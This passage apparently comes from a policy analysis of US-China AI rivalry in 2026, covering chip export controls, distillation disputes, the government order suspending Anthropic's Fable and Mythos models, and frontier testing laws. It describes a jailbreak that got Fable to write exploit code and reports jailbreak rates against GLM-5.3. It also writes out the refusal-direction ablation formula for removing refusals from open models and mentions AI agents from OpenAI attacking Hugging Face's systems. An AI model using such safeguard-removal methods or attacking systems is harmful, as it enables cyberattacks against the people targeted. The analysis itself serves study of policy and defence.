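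In August Beijing allowed the first Nvidia H200 chips into China, for ByteDance and Tencent, under its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, according to Reuters. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s and gave no reason.

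For most of 2026, China's government did more than America's to keep H200s out of China. This weakens the long-standing argument of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that American restrictions push China towards self-sufficiency and that sales would slow this down. Beijing continued to favour Huawei when Washington relaxed the restrictions. Huang could reply that the change came too late, because Chinese leaders had already learned from the 2022 controls not to depend on American suppliers.

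Chinese chips still only partly replace Nvidia's. According to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Nvidia's chips remain better, and Beijing accepts worse hardware now to build demand for its own industry. Many developers use Huawei chips to run models, which is easier than training them. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

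### How a gap in computing becomes a gap in time

The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, by the estimate that Parrack uses, yet Chinese models trail American ones by only months. The two figures are compatible because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of *A* each year, and the leader's training runs are *G* times as large as the follower's, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

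log *G* / log *A* years.

With *G* = 9, the calculated lag is two years at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, a factor of 3 a year, and a little over six months at the fastest, a factor of 60 a year. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is near the lower end of this range. The calculation assumes that the follower learns every improvement as soon as the leader does and that total computing power is a fair guide to the size of training runs. Copying the leader's models or getting better chips would shorten the lag.

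Chinese developers seem to get better chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. Some of these chips may have been smuggled. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, writes that Megaspeed, a Chinese company, made deals with Nvidia worth a reported $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The House committee also says that some of Nvidia's licence applications relied on companies that may be fronts for smugglers.

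Much of the training may have happened in data centres outside China, on chips that Chinese companies rented over the internet. American law did not clearly forbid this, because the controls covered shipping chips, not using them remotely. A Chinese developer could therefore train a frontier model in Malaysia without bringing any banned chips into China.

BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. A group of 760 H200s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to do research or serve some customers, but not to train a frontier model in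 a reasonable time. To stop companies from splitting a run between sites, the rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share work over a network. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Of all the American chip rules, the one on remote access is aimed most directly at large training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual attribution for an agency's own rule. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between 44 and 62 billion dollars in data-centre revenue next year. A loss that large suggests that export earnings were not the government's only concern.

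The rule also gives some American companies an advantage. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials consider the risk of diversion high there. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if they qualify, although the exporter must report the sales. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia while its Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The government may find American companies easier to supervise, but if that is the reason for the exemption, a Malaysian company willing to accept the same inspections should get the same treatment.

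### Later models, or less careful ones

There is fairly good evidence that export controls delay Chinese models. It is harder to tell whether they also change how carefully developers work, because nobody has published figures on how much Chinese developers spent on safety before and after the controls.

A shortage of chips does not by itself prevent testing. The training run described above used 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 2.9 million chip-days. Testing the model on 100 chips for a month would use 3,000 chip-days, about 0.1% as much. Retraining it after a failed test would use more. But Z.ai faces the same chip restrictions as its Chinese competitors, so those restrictions cannot explain why it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, while Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attacking a simulated network.

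Export controls could do harm by making Chinese developers hurry, as the security dilemma predicts. A developer that is eight months behind may skip a month of testing to catch up. Chip shortages also reward developers who find ways to train with less computing power. When developers publish those methods, as DeepSeek has done, powerful models become cheaper for everyone, including people whom export rules cannot stop. The controls are therefore most useful for gaining months, and their value for safety depends on what governments and companies do in that time.

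### China uses the same tools

In July 2025, soon after Washington decided to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the chip. American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips report their location, which gave the regulator a reason to ask. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator's objection also helped Huawei, and Beijing's later conduct suggests that this mattered to officials. They licensed thousands of H200s for the country's largest internet companies, which they would have had little reason to do if they believed that Nvidia's chips could spy on users.

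The dispute also shows a difficulty for arms control. Researchers want chips whose location can be verified, so that governments can check compliance with an agreement. A buyer may see the same feature as a way for a foreign government to track or disable the buyer's computers, particularly if only one country designs it.

China's strongest tool is its control over rare earths. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export some products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It promised case-by-case review where the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with military uses. The United States had long claimed similar power over foreign products made with American technology. After Trump and Xi met that month, China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its blacklist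 to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Each government had justified its rule by national security, then suspended it in exchange for relief from the other's. This shows that both governments valued the rules as bargaining tools, though either rule may still have been useful for security.

China also tries to keep its own AI at home. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Controls on weights could reduce catastrophic risk more than most American chip rules do, because they could stop Chinese companies from publishing powerful models that anyone can modify. They would also end the free distribution that has won those companies many foreign users. If Beijing adopted them only for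 its most dangerous models, it would be accepting a real commercial loss for the sake of safety or secrecy.

### Distillation

Chip controls make distillation, or training on a leading model's answers, more attractive because it takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and others of it.

Anthropic published the most detailed accusation in February 2026. It said the three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It used internet addresses, account details and patterns in the requests to attribute more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot check this evidence because Anthropic holds the records. The counts also do not measure how much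 the Chinese models improved as a result. In April the White House announced measures against what it called "adversarial distillation".

In a September 2025 article in Nature describing R1's training, DeepSeek denied the best-known earlier accusation, that the model had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI. That is true of almost every recent model, so deliberate copying is hard to prove from a model's behaviour alone.

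The American companies say that distillation produces models that are far cheaper and have fewer safeguards. The claim about safeguards is plausible. Anthropic protects its models partly with classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. A competitor that copies the main model's answers does not get the classifiers. But it also cannot copy answers that the classifiers blocked, as may have happened with Kimi K3. The main danger is therefore that distillation brings general abilities sooner to open-weight models, whose safeguards a determined user can get around.

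The commercial harm is easier to see. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (small pieces of text) at 25 dollars per million tokens, the whole set would have cost the Chinese companies 800,000 dollars. Anthropic loses little in unpaid fees, and may even have been paid, but a competitor that learns so cheaply can undercut a company that spends billions on research.

The companies' terms of service, which forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build a competing model, however safe, show that their main concern is competition. A safety rule would forbid copying into models that lack adequate safeguards, and it would apply to an American start-up as much as to Moonshot. Measures against distillation can also reduce safety. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason, and independent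 researchers lost a way to check how the model reached its answers.

Identity checks and limits on suspicious accounts make a model harder to copy and harder to misuse for crime, even when the motive for them is commercial. They would reduce catastrophic risk most for the few models whose abilities open-weight developers cannot yet match.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, went only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it for defence. Claude Fable 5 was the same model with much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

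Researchers at Amazon then found a way to phrase requests that got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that this covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

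The government gave two different reasons. Officials told Anthropic about the way around the safeguards. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Accounts also conflict on whether the government had supported Fable's release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, but an Axios report quoted by 9to5Mac says the administration had tried to stop the release and failed.

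Anthropic disputed the danger. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. If Anthropic's tests are right, a foreign intelligence service could find elsewhere almost everything the order denied it, while defenders lost the best tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

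The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and its researchers found them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

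In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

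It proposed a common way for companies to judge how serious a jailbreak is, based on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone can find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. These promises probably did more for safety than the new classifier, since they cover future models and undiscovered dangers.

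The case counts against the view that American export rules always spare American developers. The order applied to a leading American company at the height of its commercial success, soon after it had confidentially filed to go public. It was also not simply an attack by a competitor, because Amazon, which sells its own models, has a large investment in Anthropic and stood to lose money from the shutdown.

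But the government did not treat similar models alike. GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities and stayed on sale, even to foreigners. Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration since it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers therefore saw the order as punishment. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for the administration, could not tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about security. He called it "simply cartoonish" that a government that wanted to sell advanced chips to China would keep the British from using American models. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own product as dangerous. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at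 the government's request, so Anthropic's main competitor also came under pressure, though in a milder form.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation about military intelligence users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it lacked that power. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

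Kessler told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to. He denied that it was "based on a phone call", after a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A published standard would also have let other developers fix the same weakness, whereas they could learn from a private letter only that BIS might act against them too. Kessler seemed content with that, and said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

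The shutdown has also changed what customers want. Some European politicians called the American government's power a "kill switch" and urged Europe to build its own AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, found that more companies, including American ones, were considering open-weight models that no government could turn off. The most capable of these came from China, and users could run them without classifiers like the ones Anthropic had spent two weeks improving.

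## Whether testing duties and limits on open-weight models shut out rivals

About two weeks after Fable returned to the market, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price. Lawfare reported that Moonshot had promised to publish the weights on 27 July, after which no official could switch the model off. American officials, executives and investors argued for the rest of the month over whether companies in the United States should have access to such models. A ban would have protected American developers from a cheaper competitor. A duty to test models could have a similar effect if only rich companies can afford the tests.

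### The dispute of July 2026

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. According to its anonymous sources, officials had considered four measures in 2025. The first would have put several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. The second was a public warning from two security offices. The third was an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. The fourth was a set of rules that Commerce drafted under its supply-chain powers. Officials who opposed regulation stopped all four, but at least one of the most influential of these opponents had since left the White House.

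One source said that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. The source did not name the companies. David Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A White House official called the reports of a ban "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. There is good evidence that officials had studied restrictions, but not that Trump was about to approve one.

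The industry responded on 24 July with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter. Rigsby's *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models* counted 25 signatory companies at its launch. The count had risen to 32 the next day in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), and to 235 by 2 August in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft closed the list at more than 270.

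The signatories argued that open weights let businesses use advanced AI without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier, and let outsiders find and fix a model's flaws. They admitted that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them, but opposed a ban. They defended distillation as an ordinary technique but accepted legal action against unlawful copying. The letter did not mention China, so a company could sign it without defending Moonshot.

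Through a new group called the Little Tech Association, nearly 200 start-ups asked Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios not to cut off Chinese open-weight models and to use narrower safeguards instead. One member, the founder Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and called it "great for Anthropic". His number was a guess, and he had an interest in the outcome, but a young company that has built its product on a free model would clearly suffer if it had to switch to an expensive one.

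Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He saw the greater danger as an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI. If that happened, he argued, it would hardly matter whether American companies used that government's models or whether anyone published the weights. The lesser danger was that criminals might use a model for cyber or biological attacks. He said that banning American businesses from using the models would not help there either, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

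Instead, Amodei wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). They would apply to open and closed models from any country but exempt less capable ones, such as those of start-ups and universities. Amodei thought testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

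*Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), a reply in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, accused Amodei of using security to protect "a closed-source monopoly business model". It pointed out that American laboratories also use distillation, and that a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief had reportedly built on DeepSeek's architecture. It misrepresented Amodei on one point, since he had written that the danger of misuse did not depend on whether an open model came from China. The charge fits the chip controls better, because Amodei does want those to target China.

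### What each party stood to gain

| Party | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Against restricting open weights | Sell the chips and servers that open models run on |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | Against | Rent computers to customers who run open models |
| Meta | Against | Publishes open-weight models |
| OpenAI | Against | Loses sales to cheap open models, but wants fewer officials deciding what it may release |
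| DoorDash, Replit and many start-ups | Against | Pay less for AI |
| Anthropic | Against a ban, for compulsory testing, chip controls and action on distillation | Sells access to closed models, and already tests them |

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, describes several of the companies' interests in keeping these models available. Nvidia's largest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, want to depend on it less, and some are designing their own chips. Nvidia could replace that business by selling to companies that run open models. OpenAI had just worked "very closely" with the government before releasing GPT-5.6, and a ban on Chinese models would have set a precedent for more intervention.

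Some signatories used Chinese models themselves. DoorDash routed some internal tasks through Kimi. SpaceX, another signatory, had bought Anysphere, whose coding model Composer 2 started from a version of Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Amazon's cloud business gains from open models, but its investment in Anthropic may lose from them.

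Amodei conceded that a ban on Chinese models would shield Anthropic from competition, though he denied wanting that. His own proposals might protect the company more effectively. A ban would have kept Kimi only from customers in the United States, while chip controls and action on distillation slow the work of its developer, Moonshot, for customers everywhere. Compulsory testing would add little to what Anthropic already spends. But unlike a ban, which would have placed no requirements on Anthropic, testing would apply to its own models, and a failure could delay a product worth billions.

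### What the American government has done since

The administration first distinguished open models from copying. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios praised legitimate distillation as part of open innovation and condemned the covert, industrial kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table" for companies whose conduct amounted to theft.

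In early August the White House completed a framework for voluntary testing of unreleased American models but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for review and that the text explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release. An American company that cooperates may therefore wait up to 30 days while a Chinese competitor releases its model immediately. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed more worried about a closed AI oligopoly than about Chinese competition. His reading is hard to reconcile with the theory that the leading closed developers had captured the administration.

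Officials have repeatedly threatened to use the Entity List, which limits what Americans may export to the companies on it. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October it still had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and anyone can still download its models. Listing a company may frighten large customers away, but it doesn't affect copies already on their computers.

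In September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). American measures against distillation and against renting chips abroad have since delayed Chinese releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). These measures are close to two of the three things Amodei asked for.

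Two proposals in Congress would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese AI models, or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to ban models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. The ban would also cover any model substantially derived from theirs, even after retraining, which would probably include Cursor's Composer 2. By mid-October neither proposal had become law.

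In November officials were discussing a milder idea, which AsiaOne describes as a "name and shame" campaign. Companies would have to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, though it says that most of its AI is American and that approved American providers run the Chinese models. A government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. The administration had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over their open models.

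The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They also warn that some developers have begun asking large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. Both are good reasons for a hospital or power company to know which models it relies on. However, disclosure does little about misuse, because criminals who download a model will not post a notice on a website saying they use it. A rule meant only to trace weak security would also require companies to name the American models they use.

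### Why nobody can recall a published model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model's trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with them, and anyone who downloads the weights can change those refusals. The classifiers and account checks that protect closed models are not included.

The usual way is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further. An attacker collects some harmful requests, pairs them with helpful answers and trains on the pairs until the model stops refusing. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that even this is often unnecessary. They ran open chat models on harmful and harmless requests and compared the average internal activity. The difference gave a single direction, *r*, that was associated with refusing. They then changed each matrix of weights *W* that adds to this activity into

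*W*′ = *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*),

where *r* has length one and *r*ᵀ is the same list of numbers written as a row. The edited model can no longer produce activity in that direction, so it mostly stops refusing, while its other abilities change little. The method worked on 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

The House committees estimated that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars of computing, but many attackers would not need to strip them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model also built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial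 reason to publicise a rival's weaknesses, but CAISI had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

There is less evidence of harm. Blanco cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert thought this weakened the case for a ban. But it is only weak evidence of safety, because developers have no record of what people do with private copies. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October.

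Defenders benefit from open weights too. When AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face's systems, safeguards on several closed models blocked investigators' requests, and the investigators completed their work with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to China Daily. Companies can also retrain an open model to fix its flaws. Thomson Reuters says it substantially retrained Qwen to meet its standards for accuracy and neutrality. But retraining improves only the copies that people choose to replace, and an attacker will keep using the old version.

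How fast defenders can act largely determines whether publishing a model helps them more than it helps attackers. UK AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If companies with early access to a strong closed model fixed a fifth of their remaining flaws each month, about 41% of the flaws would be left if a similar open model arrived after four months, and 21% if it arrived after seven. In biology, a few months' delay would not give defenders enough time to catch up. Amodei argues that a capable model might soon help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

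The signatories of the July letter therefore had a stronger case about software than about disease. They were also right that thieves can steal closed models and governments can suspend them overnight. Those risks are a reason to have several suppliers, some offering open models, but they don't justify publishing every model, however dangerous.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

If users can undo a model's refusals, developers might do better to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in 2025 with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data, then tried to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.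 Filtering did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities. Its main weakness was that the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance from a search engine.

Moonshot tried something similar for hacking. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Kimi K3.

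Moonshot's reduction was small next to the progress since Kimi K3. The score rose by 48 percentage points instead of 57.5, so the company gave up about a sixth of the gain. Even after the reduction, the model was far better at hacking than the one that had alarmed American officials in July. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account of the work frank and unusual for a product launch, but noted that outsiders could not check the figures before Moonshot released the weights.

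Hacking skills are probably harder to filter out of a model than dangerous knowledge of biology. A model that can find and fault-fix programs has most of the skills needed to exploit them, and Moonshot was selling K3.1 Pro mainly as a better programmer. Software companies have far less use for knowledge of how to handle biological viruses, so a developer gives up less by removing it. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, a different way of making open models safer.

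Moonshot's decision is also evidence that Chinese developers will not always put speed ahead of safety. The company accepted a lower score in a field where developers advertise their scores, though no known law required it to. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears of AI-powered attacks. Washington was also threatening sanctions at the time, so Moonshot may have hoped to look less dangerous to American officials, but limiting the model's hacking ability helps protect potential targets whatever the motive.

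A fair test of an open model has to include what a skilled user can turn it into. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copies were less capable in these areas than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added little to what other open models could already do. A government could require the same kind of test without deciding in advance that open models are too dangerous.

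### Who the testing laws cover

Existing laws rely mostly on computation and money, because these are easier to measure than danger. The table covers the heaviest duties in three of these laws.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Developer's annual revenue | Any | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
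| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety plan, report on each new model, report incidents | Similar to California's |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Exemption for open weights | None at this level | None | None |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
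| Start | August 2025, with fines a year later | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model poses serious risk if the computation used to train it exceeds a set figure. The developer can argue that the model is safe anyway, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to a smaller model that is unusually capable. The Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, names four risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also asks developers to use outside evaluators unless the model is clearly no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or they cannot find anyone qualified.

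Below 10^25 operations, the Act lets developers of open models skip most of the technical paperwork if they publish the weights under a free and open licence. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require very large users to seek separate permission. The new Chinese licences that the House committees describe could therefore lose the exemption, as would an American licence with the same clause.

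California and New York require less, because they let developers choose their own tests. In California, frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties, mainly to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents. Such laws may require little that Anthropic doesn't already do, but they seem unlikely to shut anyone out, because a start-up can write a safety plan without hiring a large staff.

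Official cost estimates are of little help. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system, such as a program that screens job applicants. That estimate did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later. Expert testing of a frontier model must cost far more than 7,000 euros, though probably much less than training the model.

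### Two thresholds and two developers

Reflection AI, an American start-up, published its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them at a time, according to Zhou. A common estimate of the computation in a training run is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. If Reflection trained Beam on 30 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a recent model, the run took about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is less than half the EU's threshold and about 4% of California's. Beam would have needed some 72 trillion tokens to reach the first and 720 trillion to reach the second. Extra training by trial and error would add to the total, but probably not enough to reach the Californian figure.

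By contrast, a large developer with annual revenue of 10 billion dollars that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations meets both tests. If the duties require ten specialists at 400,000 dollars each and a million dollars of outside testing, they cost 5 million dollars a year, or 0.05% of its revenue. The highest European fine would be 300 million dollars, enough to concern its directors. A Californian fine of 1 million dollars is less than the developer's revenue in an hour, so California's law depends more on publicity than on fines.

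A start-up with 50 million dollars in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations faces the EU's full duties and none of California's. A fixed safety cost of 5 million dollars would take a tenth of its revenue. But the training run would need about 21 million hours on Nvidia H200 chips at 40% of their top speed, which costs 42 million dollars if each chip rents for 2 dollars an hour. A company that can raise that much can probably raise another eighth of it for safety. The fixed cost is a burden, but it seldom decides whether a newcomer can build a frontier model.

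The revenue test has the opposite fault. Z.ai earned far less than 500 million dollars in 2025, so California's heavier duties did not apply to it when it published GLM-5.3, however capable the model was. A well-funded laboratory with no products yet would also be exempt. If a richer company gained control of such a laboratory, the owner's revenue would count too. Nvidia's revenue would count, for example, if it bought all of Reflection, in which it has already invested about 800 million dollars.

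Compute thresholds also become less effective as methods improve. Even at the slowest rate that Barnett cites, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 about two years later, and would then no longer trigger the EU's presumption either. Lowering the thresholds would bring in more start-ups and universities, many of them with harmless models. Giving models a short capability test, then fuller tests if they score well, would avoid much of this problem.

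### China's registration rules

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. They exempt companies that use a model only internally or for research. Providers of services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include any popular chatbot, must assess the service's security and register with the government.

A technical document from February 2024 sets out the tests a provider must pass. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, draw at least 1,000 of them, and get acceptable answers to 90%. A second bank must hold at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of a sample. To keep companies from blocking everything, a third bank contains harmless questions about subjects such as Chinese history and politics, and the model may refuse no more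 than 5% of those. The tests are specific and a company can repeat them, unlike those in many Western safety plans. But they measure political and social content far more than the model's ability to help with a mass attack.

The rules do not openly forbid foreign models, but they make such models hard to offer. The 2024 document told companies building on someone else's model to choose one already registered. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, nearly all built by Chinese companies on Chinese models. Apple chose Alibaba to help provide AI features on iPhones in China instead of OpenAI, which it uses elsewhere. It is hard to tell how much of this exclusion comes from registration, because OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve customers in China.

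An American developer that wanted to register would have to censor its model and accept supervision by the Chinese government. These requirements raise rivals' costs inside China, as Wong and Fedasiuk fear Chinese standards will do abroad.

Registration has done little to limit dangerous open models. Z.ai was among the first companies to register a chatbot, in August 2023, and three years later it could publish the most capable open hacking model in the world. The rules control what a chatbot tells the Chinese public, but the danger from published weights comes mostly from what people elsewhere do with them.

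### Danger, size and origin

One way to tell these rules apart is to ask whether they would treat GLM-5.3 the same if an American start-up, rather than Z.ai, had published it, since the weights would be just as dangerous in a criminal's hands.

| Rule or proposal | What decides who is covered | Effect of changing the developer's nationality |
|---|---|---|
| US procurement bills | Origin | The restriction disappears |
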